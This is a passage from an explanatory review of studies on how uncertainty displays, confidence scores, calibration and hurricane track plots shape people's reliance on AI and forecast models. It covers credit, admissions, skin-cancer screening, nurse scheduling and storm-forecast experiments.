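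Accuracy did not differ significantly between the point and distribution conditions (F(1,588) = 0.28, p = .60) or between the needle and dotplot conditions (F(1,588) = 0.16, p = .69). With 300 people on each side of these comparisons, a difference of more than about a fifth of a standard deviation is unlikely. A smaller difference is possible, and it would matter because the total benefit was 0.27.

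One likely reason for the null result is that people rarely need the distribution to make a yes/no decision. Suppose the 100 probabilities that an applicant is a good credit risk lie between 62% and 78%, with an average of 70%. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, "good" is the better answer, and it would still be if the probabilities ranged from 50% to 90% with the same average. A bus rider, however, chooses among many possible times and needs to know the chance of missing the bus at each. The null result therefore doesn't contradict the bus experiment by Fernandes and colleagues.

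It is also unclear how good the AI's uncertainty estimates were. Marusich's team checked them against the true answers with the Brier score, the average squared distance between the probability and the outcome:

$$B = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}(y - p_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of "good credit risk" for copy $i$, and $y$ is 1 if the applicant was a good risk and 0 otherwise. The researchers used the scores to choose between models and say their method would be "reckless and naive" without the true answers. They also report that the score was low when the AI was right and high when it was wrong.

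The formula produces that pattern almost automatically, so the pattern isn't evidence that the probabilities were calibrated. If every copy gives a probability of 60%, the score is 0.16 when the applicant is a good risk and 0.36 when the applicant is a bad one, but a participant sees 60% in both cases.

### Question marks against a violin plot

Zhao and colleagues compared a detailed display with a very simple one. Participants acted as university admissions officers and used test scores, grades and other facts to predict how applicants ranked, from 0 to 100, on their chance of admission. A linear regression model also predicted the rankings, and people who saw its prediction could adopt it or enter their own.

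One display surrounded the prediction with a violin plot, a shape that is widest at the most likely values and shows the upper and lower limits of the range. The other showed a row of question marks, with more of them gold when the model was less certain.

The question marks are an ordinal display. Three gold question marks indicate more uncertainty than two, but they don't show how much more, or how far the prediction might be from the truth.

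The study tested one group of 50 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk and a second group of 27, who saw different applicants. Each person predicted the ranks of six applicants under five displays, two of which left out the model's prediction. The researchers chose three applicants for whom the model's predictions were fairly certain and three unusual ones for whom they were not. Participants earned $3 plus a bonus of up to $1 for small errors.

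The table shows how often people adopted the model's prediction.

| | Prediction alone | With violin plot | With question marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low uncertainty, first group | 59% | 65% | 74% |
| Low uncertainty, second group | 56% | 69% | 70% |
| High uncertainty, first group | 58% | 53% | 52% |
| High uncertainty, second group | 38% | 44% | 30% |

In both groups, adoption depended most on the model's uncertainty when people saw question marks. Adoption was 22 percentage points higher for low-uncertainty applicants in the first group and 40 points higher in the second. With the violin plot, the differences were 12 and 25 points.

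The evidence that question marks work better is weaker than these figures suggest. The two uncertainty displays together significantly increased adoption for low-uncertainty applicants in both groups, but had no significant effect for high-uncertainty applicants. The difference between the question marks and the violin plot was significant for low-uncertainty applicants only in the first group, and for high-uncertainty applicants only in the second.

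On the trust questionnaire, both groups nevertheless rated the model as more reliable with the violin plot than with the question marks. A designer who relied on those ratings would have picked the violin plot, even though it did less to help people adjust their reliance on the model.

Neither display significantly reduced people's errors compared with the prediction alone. Zhao and colleagues counted rejecting the model as appropriate when its uncertainty was high, but the unusual applicants were hard for people to predict too. Even for these applicants, people who saw the model's predictions erred by about 5 percentile points less on average than people who did not. The model was probably still worth following in many of those cases, so rejecting it more often would not have helped. Zhang's participants faced the same problem when they predicted incomes.

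### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

Neither Marusich and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues found that one uncertainty display led to better final answers than another. Zhao's team did find signs that the form of the display affected how often people adopted the model's predictions, a measure that Marusich's team did not report. This explains part of the conflict between Zhao's results and Marusich's finding that the form of the display did not matter.

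The displays also differed in how much interpretation they required. All four displays in Marusich's second experiment showed probabilities, which readers can compare with 50%. A violin plot has no such reference point, so readers have to decide whether a shape is wide. The designer has already made that judgement when a display uses question marks. People who saw question marks also mentioned the model's uncertainty more often when they explained their choices.

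Other differences could have contributed. Participants in Zhao's experiment saw every display, which may have drawn their attention to the contrast between displays, and they were not told the right answer after each prediction. They had also passed a quiz on the displays, which 56 of the 162 people who started it failed. An untrained group might have had more trouble with the violin plot.

The better display probably depends on the decision. A few ordered levels may be enough for someone who only has to accept an answer or check it. Someone who has to choose an amount, such as how early to leave or how much stock to order, needs the values that those levels leave out. The designer also decides where each level begins, and people with more at stake might set those boundaries elsewhere.

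### Gig drivers and their earnings estimates

Participants in online experiments risk a small bonus at most. *Missing Pieces* (Chen, Sadeh and colleagues, 2024) tested displays on 51 drivers in Los Angeles, New York, Chicago and Houston. They drove for services such as Uber and DoorDash, and their income depended on when they chose to work. For seven working days, a tool recommended hours to each driver and estimated what they would earn, based on past earnings in their city. The researchers paid the drivers for taking part, whether or not they worked the recommended hours.

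Each driver saw one of four versions. The first gave average earnings for the week, and the second gave an average for each day. The third gave a range for the week and for each hour, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of past earnings, along with the average. The fourth gave the same range but hedged the text, describing what a driver following the schedule would earn on average rather than what "you will earn".

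| Version | Trust before the first day (1 to 5) | Continued reliance, compared with the weekly average |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly average | 3.34 | |
| Daily averages | 3.63 | +27 points |
| Range | 4.18 | +18 points |
| Range with hedged text | 3.37 | +27 points |

Drivers who saw the plain range trusted the tool significantly more at the start than those who saw the weekly average (p = .028), although Chen and colleagues had expected ranges to lower trust by making the tool's possible errors visible. The hedged text removed the plain range's advantage. After seven days, trust no longer differed significantly between the versions.

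The researchers counted drivers as relying on the tool if they planned to use it at least as much the next day and then completed that day's survey. By this measure, daily averages and the hedged range led to significantly more reliance than the weekly average, although neither had raised trust. Chen's team suggest that these versions gave drivers more realistic expectations, so they were less likely to give up. When a day's earnings matched or beat the estimate, the share of drivers who continued to rely on the tool was 21 points higher, even at the same level of trust.

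Each version had only about 13 drivers, and 18 of the 51 did not finish the seven days. The reliance measure partly reflects these dropouts, who may have tired of the surveys rather than the tool. The measure also doesn't show whether drivers followed good recommendations and ignored bad ones, so the study covers trust and continued use, not appropriate reliance.

In interviews with seven drivers, three of the four who had seen a range liked it. These three paid more attention to the optimistic end than to the average, at least some of the time. One of them lost trust in the tool largely because the pessimistic figure seemed too low. He and another driver found it hard to believe that anyone could earn so little, although by definition one in ten past results had been even lower.

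### Hospital staff and forecast bands

In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested a prototype with 16 staff at a German hospital. Twelve were ward managers or their assistants, who plan shifts, and four were nurses. The prototype showed forecasts of how many nurses a ward would need over the next 30 days and how many would be absent. The researchers adjusted the data for the test and drew the uncertainty ranges by hand.

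Each participant used three versions of the display. One showed each forecast as a line, and another added a shaded band for the 95% range. The third also let people compare past forecasts with what had happened. An information button explained that a wider band meant a more uncertain forecast.

Participants had little trouble finding the days on which the schedule needed changes. Rollwagen's team graded their answers with the F1 score, which is 1 when a person names all the right days and no wrong ones. The average was 0.96 with the line alone and 0.94 with the band. But the average was 0.38 when people used the band to find the days with the least uncertain demand, and 0.31 for the days with the most uncertain absences.

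Many participants judged uncertainty by the height of the band instead of its width. Even after reading the explanation, they took its peak for the most uncertain day and its lowest point for the least uncertain. Some also confused the band with the forecast itself. When past forecasts were added, participants found more of the days on which absences were most uncertain, but their answers about demand did not improve significantly. Everyone saw that version last, so practice may explain the gain.

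The band also made people less confident in their decisions. On a scale from 1 to 7, average confidence was 5.00 with the line alone and 3.94 with the band, a significant difference (p = .006). With past forecasts added, it was 4.44, which did not differ significantly from either.

Lower confidence can be an improvement. A planner who sees only a line may feel 90% sure that five nurses will be enough on a day when there is a 30% chance that the ward will need a sixth. If the band lowers the planner's confidence to 70%, that confidence matches the actual chance that five will be enough. A useful band would lower confidence most on the days when the forecast is least certain.

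Rollwagen and colleagues asked for one confidence rating per version, so their results can't show whether this happened. The misreadings make it doubtful, because a planner who confuses height with uncertainty will doubt the wrong days. People's confidence also wasn't significantly related to how well they answered the questions that all three versions shared. The study shows that people felt surer of their decisions with the line alone, but it doesn't show that those decisions were better.

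Even staff who understood the band didn't always know how to use it. One asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty?" Another's answer was to schedule spare staff on days when absences were hard to predict. Rollwagen's team recommend displaying suggested actions like this one, along with coloured risk categories or a warning when uncertainty passes a threshold. These would be ordinal displays, like the question marks, and the team has not yet tested them. A planner would still need the range to decide how many spare nurses to schedule.

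The study included 16 people from one hospital, so it can't show how common these problems are. Its findings also conflict with earlier experiments in which people understood such ranges without an explanation and became more confident. Rollwagen and colleagues, who cite those experiments, suggest that the difference may come from the specialised users and setting.

### How much detail to show

*Uncertainty-Awareness in AI-Augmented Decision-Making* (Jaki, Jussupow and Benlian, 2025) reports an online experiment in which 101 health professionals and advanced medical students received an AI's diagnostic recommendations with no, moderate or high detail about the AI's uncertainty.

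Both the moderate and the high amount gave participants a more accurate idea of what the AI could do and reduced their mental effort. These two changes helped explain the effect on appropriate reliance. The high amount did not make the AI seem more transparent, and perceived transparency did not explain any of the effect on reliance.

Jaki and colleagues conclude that a moderate amount of detail works best. Their finding on transparency only weakly supports this, since transparency did not affect reliance in their analysis. The high amount also reduced mental effort instead of overloading people, so the argument for moderation is mainly that further detail may add little. How the displays worked is less certain than what effects they had, because the researchers assigned people to different amounts of detail but could not assign them a level of understanding or effort.

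## Skin cancer screening: percentages, frequencies and miscalibrated confidence

A designer who shows a confidence score has to decide how to word it and check that the number is right. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, studied both problems with lay people who checked photographs for skin cancer, as users of a phone app might at home.

### The screening task

The 50 participants were mostly young, highly educated students, and none had training in diagnosing skin cancer. After memorising five warning signs, such as asymmetry, each person judged 15 photographs. Three showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and 12 showed harmless moles. For each photograph, participants answered "benign" or "cancer" and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then saw the AI's answer and gave a final answer and a new confidence rating, but never learned whether they had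 been right.

The AI was right on 12 of the 15 photographs. Its answer appeared in one of four forms, depending on the participant's group:

- the answer alone;
- the answer with the model's raw confidence, such as "AI Confidence: 82";
- the answer with its calibrated confidence, which for the same photograph was "AI Confidence: 72";
- the answer with the calibrated confidence as a frequency, in a sentence explaining that the AI would call 72 of 100 similar samples benign and that 51 of those 72 would be benign.

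Psychologists have long recommended frequencies, which Zhang's income experiment also used, because people often reason better about counts of cases than about probabilities.

### How developers recalibrate a score

The raw scores in the skin experiment were too high. They averaged 88% on the 15 photographs, although the AI was right on only 80%. To correct such scores, developers take cases that the model did not see in training and compare its scores with the outcomes. The simplest method, binning, groups answers with similar scores and replaces each score with the share of right answers in its group. Here is a hypothetical example with 1,000 answers:

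| Raw score | Answers | Right answers | Recalibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 300 | 165 | 55% |
| 75% | 300 | 195 | 65% |
| 90% | 400 | 280 | 70% |

The usual summary of how far the scores are off is the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\big|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$, out of $n$ in total, and $\mathrm{acc}_m$ and $\mathrm{conf}_m$ are the group's accuracy and average confidence. The raw scores in the example have an error of $0.3 \times 5 + 0.3 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 20 = 12.5$ percentage points. The recalibrated scores fit these 1,000 answers perfectly because they were calculated from those same answers, so developers have to measure the remaining error on new cases.

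Cao and colleagues used beta calibration, which fits a smooth curve instead of using separate groups. On 50 test images, the error fell from 11 to 6 percentage points. The average score on the 15 photographs fell to 80%, the same as the AI's accuracy.

The 51 in their frequency sentence comes from multiplying the calibrated score by itself, since $100 \times 0.72 \times 0.72 \approx 51$. This treats the AI as if it answered "benign" at random for 72% of similar photographs. A real model that gives each of 100 similar photographs a 72% score for "benign" would call them all benign and be right about 72 times. A reader who divides 51 by 72 still gets about the right percentage, but the multiplication makes differences between photographs look larger. For example, scores of 60% and 95% become counts of 36 and 90.

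### Better use of the score, but no less over-reliance

Participants' first answers disagreed with the AI's in 375 of 750 cases, and they switched to its answer in 200 of these. In the group shown frequencies, people were more likely to switch when the AI was more confident (χ² = 26.05, p < .001). In the other three groups, including the one shown calibrated percentages, switching was not significantly related to the AI's confidence.

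None of the displays significantly reduced over-reliance. The table shows how often people who had started with the right answer switched to the AI's wrong one.

| Display | Switches to a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Answer alone | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| Raw percentage | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| Calibrated percentage | 14 of 23 (61%) |
| Calibrated frequency | 12 of 21 (57%) |

The differences could easily be due to chance (p = .72), although a moderate effect could go undetected in groups this small. Across all four groups, the counts imply that people switched about as often when the AI was wrong (46 of 86 cases, 53%) as when it was right (154 of 289, 53%), so disagreeing with the AI did not protect them from its mistakes. Accuracy still rose from 53% to 67% because the AI was usually right, but accepting all its answers would have raised accuracy to 80%.

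The AI's three mistakes help explain why people could use the frequencies and still accept wrong answers.

| Photograph | AI's wrong answer | AI's raw confidence | People right before advice | People right after advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | Benign | 94% | 86% | 46% |
| Mole | Cancer | 82% | 74% | 32% |
| Mole | Cancer | 64% | 12% | 4% |

Most participants recognised the melanoma until they saw that the AI had classified it as benign. The AI's confidence in this wrong answer was very high, so someone who followed its confidence closely would have been more likely to accept the answer. The display can show only the information in the model's score. Participants' own knowledge could have complemented the AI's, but the screen included no prompt to use it.

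The evidence for frequencies is also weaker than the p-value suggests, because each group had only about a dozen people and the test treated their repeated answers as if they were independent. The larger differences between the counts may have made the AI's confidence easier to notice. If so, an ordinary frequency such as "72 out of 100" might not work as well. People who saw frequencies did not report understanding the AI's uncertainty any better than those who saw percentages.

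### First answers and confirmation bias

Participants changed their first answer in only 6 of the 375 cases where the AI agreed with it. The display could therefore affect final answers mainly when the AI disagreed, though it could still affect how sure participants felt when the AI agreed.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to give too much weight to evidence that supports one's existing beliefs. In this experiment, it appeared when a person and the AI had made the same mistake. The AI's agreement then raised people's confidence by an average of 13 points if they saw only its answer and 10 points if they also saw its raw confidence. Among people shown frequencies, confidence fell by 2.5 points, a significant difference from both other groups. When the shared answer was right, confidence rose by similar amounts in every group.

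Some increase in confidence is reasonable, since agreement with an AI that is right 80% of the time is evidence. But the increase should be smaller when the AI is unsure. About two thirds of the mistakes people shared with the AI came from the mole it called cancer with only 64% confidence, so people who understood the score had good reason not to feel reassured.

Frequencies also did better than calibrated percentages when the AI had at first disagreed with the person and the person's final answer was right. In these cases, people's confidence rose by 1 point with frequencies and fell by 13 points with calibrated percentages. It also rose by 1 point when people saw no score, so here the frequencies may only have avoided a harm that the percentages caused.

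Participants' first answers also affected whether they switched to the AI's answer. They answered "cancer" in 59% of cases, although only 20% of the photographs showed it. When they disagreed with the AI, the odds of switching were 60% lower if they had first said "cancer" than if they had said "benign". The odds also fell by about a third for every additional 10 points of initial confidence.

Cao and colleagues attribute people's preference for answering "cancer" to the stakes of a mistake. A missed melanoma can be fatal, while a false alarm may lead to an unnecessary appointment. Accuracy counts both mistakes equally, so some of the people who rejected the AI's correct "benign" answers may have done so out of caution rather than confusion.

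### When 90% means 70%

A miscalibrated score can lead someone to the wrong action even if they read it correctly. Suppose an app shows "benign, 90%", but only 70% of the moles that get this score are benign. A user who would see a doctor if the risk of cancer were above 20% would see a 10% risk and stay home. Of every 100 such users, 30 would have cancer. If the app had shown 70%, all of them would have gone to the doctor.

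The error matters less for a user who would see a doctor at a risk of 5%, because the displayed probability and the real one would both lead to an appointment. A wrong score changes the decision only if the user's threshold lies between the two.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how people respond to AI confidence scores that are too high or too low. Participants looked at photographs of New York, Chicago and San Francisco and named the city, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. On their own, participants were right about 65% of the time and the AI 70%. The AI's confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group, with individual scores up to 15 points higher or lower.

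Each of the two experiments had 126 participants, 42 per group. Participants did 10 practice tasks and then 30 test tasks without feedback. In the first experiment, the researchers didn't tell them whether the AI's confidence was accurate. In the second, they told participants before practice whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and showed them the correct answers during practice.

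| AI's average confidence | AI advice adopted, not told | AI advice adopted, told | Accuracy gain, not told | Accuracy gain, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40% | 45% | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70% (well calibrated) | 57% | 59% | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 70% | 46% | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

In the first experiment, people followed more of the AI's advice when it was overconfident, including more wrong advice. They followed less when it was underconfident, and rejected more correct advice. Both kinds of miscalibration significantly reduced the benefit of the advice, but only 26% of people with the overconfident AI and 29% of those with the underconfident one noticed it.

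In the second experiment, about three quarters noticed. People with the overconfident AI followed less wrong advice than those in the first experiment, but they also rejected more right advice, so their accuracy did not significantly improve. The warning justifiably lowered their trust in the scores, but it also lowered their trust in the AI's answers, from 5.2 to 4.4 on the questionnaire, although the AI was still right 70% of the time. Trust in the underconfident AI's answers fell too, from 5.0 to 4.4.

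The warning may have been too strong. Its example of overconfidence was an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points. The AI in the experiments had a gap of only 10 points, with an average confidence of 80% and an accuracy of 70%. A user who subtracts 20 points from its average score ends up at 60%, which is too low. A specific correction, such as "when this AI says 80%, it is right 70% of the time", might have worked better, but Li and colleagues did not test one. Their experiments also cannot separate the effect of the warning from that of the feedback that came with it.

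### Scores that point the wrong way

In 2026, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues reported a much larger effect in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. After answering, participants saw advice from a scripted AI, labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answers. The AI was right on 10 of the puzzles.

The researchers called a label calibrated if it was high for a right answer or low for a wrong one, and miscalibrated if it was the other way round. Everyone saw eight calibrated labels, seven miscalibrated ones and five medium ones. Advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with calibrated labels (95% interval 18 to 23) and by 2 points on those with miscalibrated labels (0 to 4).

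Fregosi's team also measured automation bias among people who started out right and received wrong advice, dividing the odds of following the advice by the odds of rejecting it. The result was 0.14 with calibrated labels and 0.46 with miscalibrated ones. The corresponding measure for rejecting right advice, among people who started out wrong, rose from 0.54 to 6.29. The miscalibrated labels therefore did more harm by leading people to reject right advice than by leading them to follow wrong advice.

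These results show that people use confidence labels, but recalibration could achieve less than the results suggest. Fregosi's calibrated labels were never misleading and the miscalibrated ones always were, whereas even a calibrated model is sometimes confident and wrong. No recalibration method can produce labels that are never misleading, because the developer would have to know which answers are wrong. The two sets of labels were also shown with different puzzles, in a fixed order, and the puzzles may have differed in difficulty.

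Participants rated the advice as slightly more useful when the confidence label was calibrated (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). The level of confidence made a bigger difference, as they rated high-confidence advice 2.48 and low-confidence advice 1.87. A designer who considered only perceived usefulness might therefore label all advice "high" confidence.

### Does recalibration alone change what people do?

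Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, tested a more realistic correction. In one task, 150 people saw a rain forecast and said how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people said how willing they were to approve loans, first alone and then with a model's estimate that the borrower would repay. Each person judged 20 cases and learned each outcome.

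The researchers recalibrated the models with isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls as the raw score rises. Recalibration cut the expected calibration error from 8.9 to 0.8 percentage points for rain predictions and from 6.4 to 0.6 for loan predictions. But people's actions followed the calibrated predictions about as closely as the uncalibrated ones, and their trust did not differ significantly.

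Cao's participants also behaved much the same with raw and calibrated percentages, which differed by about 8 points on average. Li's scores were off by a similar amount, 10 points, but did change behaviour. One possible reason is how the scores compared with people's own accuracy. Li's participants were right 65% of the time, so an average score of 60% suggested they should trust themselves, while 80% suggested they should trust the AI. In the skin experiment, recalibration lowered the average score from 88% to 80%, which was still far above most people's confidence in their own answers.

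Nizri's team tried a further correction based on prospect theory, a theory of how people decide under risk. According to the theory, people treat a stated probability $p$ as if it were

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\big(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\big)^{1/\gamma}}$$

With $\gamma = 0.71$, which other researchers had estimated for Americans, a stated 90% feels like 79% and a stated 10% feels like 17%. To correct for this, the display should show about 90% when the real probability is 79%, so that it feels like 79% to the reader.

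In both tasks, people's actions followed these adjusted predictions significantly more closely than predictions that were only calibrated. That does not mean they made better decisions, since the correction pushes probabilities towards 0% and 100%, and people may simply react more consistently to numbers that are further apart. People trusted the adjusted predictions more than a version unrelated to the outcomes, but no more than the other versions.

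### Exaggerating confidence on purpose

The prospect-theory correction deliberately displays a number that differs from the model's best estimate. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) had already argued more broadly that designers should optimise the accuracy of the person and the AI together, even if this requires an inaccurate confidence score.

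The participants dated paintings, recognised cities, detected sarcasm and predicted incomes. They answered on a sliding scale, saw advice on the same scale and could then adjust their answer. The advice was the average answer of earlier participants, which stood in for an AI. It was right on 78% to 90% of the questions, depending on the task, while people alone were right on 64% to 73%. People changed their answers only about half the time.

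From these responses, the researchers trained a model that predicts how people react to advice. They then searched for the change to the confidence scores that would make people's final answers most accurate, using the formula

$$g(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\operatorname{sign}(A)\,(\alpha|A| + \beta)}}$$

Here $A$ is the advice in log-odds, $\alpha$ controls how fast the displayed confidence grows and $\beta$ sets its minimum. For example, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.54$ raise a confidence of 70% to 80% and one of 90% to 94%. The displayed confidence is never below 63%, and the recommended answer stays the same.

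The researchers then recruited 50 new people for each task and showed about half of them the exaggerated scores. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, reports in *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022) that accuracy was about 2 to 6 percentage points higher with these scores than with the original ones. When the researchers repeated two of the tasks with British participants, the advantage was 5.2 points. Across both countries, the improvement was statistically significant (p = .009).

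The gain depends on the advice being more accurate than the people receiving it. If the advice and the people made mistakes independently, the advice would be right in about 84% of disagreements over paintings but only 57% of those over sarcasm. Getting people to switch more often therefore helps a lot with paintings and very little with sarcasm, and the observed gains were larger on the tasks with more accurate advice. Exaggerated confidence, like Display A in the earlier example of a hundred cases, raises acceptance of advice in general. Li's overconfident AI, which was only slightly better than its users, made them less accurate than a calibrated one did.

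Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that the display can mislead its users, and say their method is not yet suitable for practical use. Zou defends it in the Stanford article by arguing that an unexaggerated score also fails to prevent mistakes if people find it too vague to act on. But higher average accuracy does not justify showing the false number to everyone. An app user who would see a doctor at a 20% risk of cancer needs the real probability, and an exaggerated "benign" could keep that person at home. Li's team add that a company with something to sell could exaggerate confidence for its own benefit.

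Users may also learn to discount exaggerated scores. Vodrahalli's participants did not find out which advice was right, and the researchers did not study how reactions change over time. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), people who worked with an AI over repeated trials learned to correct for scores that were too high or too low. They even learned to use scores that were higher when the AI was less accurate. With such experience, people might treat a displayed 80% as 70%, and the exaggeration would stop working.

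They could also lose trust in the AI altogether. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, had people bet up to 10 cents on whether an AI's answer was right, over 60 questions with feedback. One group saw accurate confidence scores throughout. Another saw five confident wrong answers after the tenth question and accurate scores from then on. The second group bet 5 cents on average and got 78% of its bets right, compared with 7 cents and 89% in the first group. Five right answers with very low confidence reduced trust less. Dhuliawala and colleagues see no contradiction with Vodrahalli's results, because those did not cover changes over time.

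Feedback is rare in some of the settings where exaggerated confidence would be most dangerous. Someone who checks their skin once a month and gets a falsely reassuring answer may never find out. They have little chance to learn to discount the score, so the argument that users will learn to do so cannot replace the argument from honesty.

There may be an honest way to get some of the same benefit. Suppose an AI shows 70% on 200 cases and is right in 140 of them. It might be right in 85 of the 100 cases where the user is unsure, and in 55 of the 100 where the user is confident. Showing 85% and 55% would be just as truthful and would make it clearer when the user should switch. This is multicalibration, which here means calibrating the AI's scores separately for each level of the user's confidence. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) proves that it removes a conflict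 between the AI's scores and the user's confidence that can prevent even a rational person from deciding optimally.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested the idea with 703 people in a card-guessing game. Players saw part of a pile, guessed the colour of a card drawn from it and then received the AI's calibrated probability. In one version, the visible cards made players' confidence fit badly with the AI's. When their first guess was not the best one, these players switched to the better guess at least 15 percentage points less often than players in the other versions. Multicalibration raised the rate of best guesses by only about 2 percentage points, though Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect larger gains from finer adjustments based on more data.

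## Hurricane tracks and COVID-19 forecasts: reading many models at once

A confidence score or a dotplot describes the uncertainty of one forecast. Weather and epidemic forecasters often have dozens of forecasts of the same event, which they can draw on one chart, leaving readers to judge how far the forecasts agree. Many of these models are physical or statistical simulations, not AI. But readers of the charts, like a doctor who learns that 3 of 4 models answer "malignant", have to decide how much confidence the agreement justifies.

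### The cone of uncertainty and the track plot

When a hurricane threatens the United States, the National Hurricane Center publishes the cone of uncertainty, a shape on a map that shows where the storm's centre will probably go. Forecasters predict the centre's position at set times over the next five days and draw a circle around each position. Each circle is large enough to contain about two thirds of the agency's errors from the previous five years for forecasts that far ahead. The cone is the outline around all the circles, and it widens because forecasts for later days have larger errors.

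The cone covers only the storm's centre, so dangerous winds can reach places far outside it. The Center builds cones from the same set of circles for a whole season, as it did for Hurricanes Harvey and Irma in 2017. The cone's width therefore doesn't show whether today's forecast is more uncertain than usual.

A track plot shows a hurricane's possible paths as separate lines. On some maps, each line comes from a different model. In the 2016 and 2017 experiments described below, the lines came from repeated runs of one simple model, which varied the storm's speed and direction using five years of past data. The storm is more likely to pass where the lines are dense, but no single line is special, because another set of runs would have produced slightly different lines.

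### Mistaking a wider cone for a bigger storm

Ruginski and colleagues tested these displays on about 200 people in 2016. *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data* (Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr, 2017) summarises the experiment. Participants saw a hurricane forecast on a map of the Gulf of Mexico and rated how much damage the storm would do at a marked location, 24 or 48 hours ahead. Each person saw one of five displays: a standard cone with a line down the middle, a cone without the line, a cone coloured by probability, a single line, or a track plot.

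People who saw any of the cones predicted more damage in the middle of the forecast at 48 hours than at the earlier time, while people who saw the track plot predicted less. The second pattern makes more sense because the storm's position is harder to predict at 48 hours, so any one place in its expected path is less likely to be hit.

Damage depends on the storm's size and strength as well as on the chance of a hit, so Padilla and colleagues asked about size and strength separately. They showed a cone or a track plot to 179 students at the University of Utah and told them to assume that the storm would hit a marked oil rig. The students saw the storm's current size or wind speed and chose one of nine circles or nine gauges to show what it would be on arrival. Neither display showed whether size or strength would change, so the best answer was the current value.

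At the centre of the forecast, people who saw the cone chose a size 0.69 steps larger (p = .04) and a wind speed 0.85 steps higher (p = .01) than people who saw the track plot. Their answers to two yes/no questions fit this result.

| Share who agreed that the display showed... | Cone | Track plot |
|---|---|---|
| the hurricane getting larger over time | 70% | 39% |
| forecasters becoming less certain of the path over time | 39% | 53% |

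Most people who saw the cone thought its growing width meant that the storm was growing, and fewer than half understood that it showed growing uncertainty. People who saw the track plot did better, but only about half of them recognised the uncertainty.

The track plot also led to an error of its own. People lowered their wind speed estimates by about 0.4 steps for every 100 km from the centre of the forecast, compared with 0.2 steps for the cone. Padilla and colleagues see this as a sign that people understood the spread of the tracks as a probability distribution. But the instructions said to assume a hit, so its probability should not have affected the answer. Some participants probably treated an unlikely hit as a weak storm.

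The US National Weather Service acknowledges that people often make subconscious assumptions about the forecast cone, and says it was never meant to communicate hazards. Ocean News reports in *National Hurricane Center to Issue New Forecast Cone Graphics* that the National Hurricane Center added inland storm watches and warnings to the map for the 2026 season. Readers can now see where officials expect dangerous conditions without guessing from the cone's shape.

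### One line through the oil rig

In a second experiment, Padilla and colleagues showed 43 students track plots with two oil rigs about 100 km apart and asked which would suffer more damage. One rig was nearer the centre of the forecast, where the tracks were denser, so it was always the better answer. One of the two rigs also lay exactly on a track.

Students chose the farther rig in 304 of 688 trials (44%) when it lay on the track, but in only 12 of 688 when the nearer rig did. In a third experiment, 35 students could also answer "equal damage", and did so in a fifth of the trials. In the rest, they chose the farther rig in 238 of 420 trials when it lay on a track and in 1 of 481 when it did not.

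Padilla (2018), in *Visual-spatial biases in ensemble cognition*, tested whether drawing more tracks would weaken this effect. Each of 200 students saw plots with 9, 17, 33 or 65 tracks and rated the damage to a single rig from 1 to 7. The tracks were straight lines at random angles, most of them near the middle of the forecast, which imitated a real track plot without using a storm model. In half of the plots, one track crossed the rig. The other half were identical except that this track lay at the same angle on the opposite side of the forecast.

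| Tracks drawn | Damage rating with a track through the rig | Damage rating without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4.55 | 2.84 | 1.71 |
| 17 | 4.27 | 2.99 | 1.28 |
| 33 | 3.98 | 2.80 | 1.18 |
| 65 | 4.24 | 2.68 | 1.56 |

Reacting to a track through the rig is partly reasonable, because someone who sees only nine lines can treat it as slight evidence that storms tend to pass there. But each of 65 lines represents only about a seventh as much probability as each of nine. The effect should therefore have almost disappeared with 65 lines, yet it was still 91% as large as with nine.

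It was also larger than with 17 or 33 tracks. One reason may be that people who see many lines think they are seeing every possibility. Only 42% of those with 65 tracks knew that the plot did not show all possible paths, compared with 63% of those with nine. People who thought it showed them all reacted more strongly to the track. The plots also had a small gap around the rig when no track crossed it, which may have stood out more among 65 lines.

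Many people used the track deliberately. Padilla asked 20 other students to think aloud as they rated the damage, and in about a third of the trials they mentioned that a track crossed the rig. Seventeen of them said they wanted more information about how to read the forecasts, including whether such a crossing mattered.

A similar problem has occurred outside the laboratory. An official assessment of Hurricane Charley, which hit southwest Florida in 2004, found that many people had focused on the line showing the predicted track. The assessment is cited in the *Final Literature Review Summary Report*, a review of research on the cone.

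### What instructions changed

Padilla then showed 80 students one of two short videos before they rated plots with nine tracks. The general video explained how such forecasts are made and that the lines are only a sample of the possible paths. The specific video added a warning about the error and practice questions on avoiding it. Padilla compared both groups with the students who had rated nine-track plots without a video in the earlier experiment.

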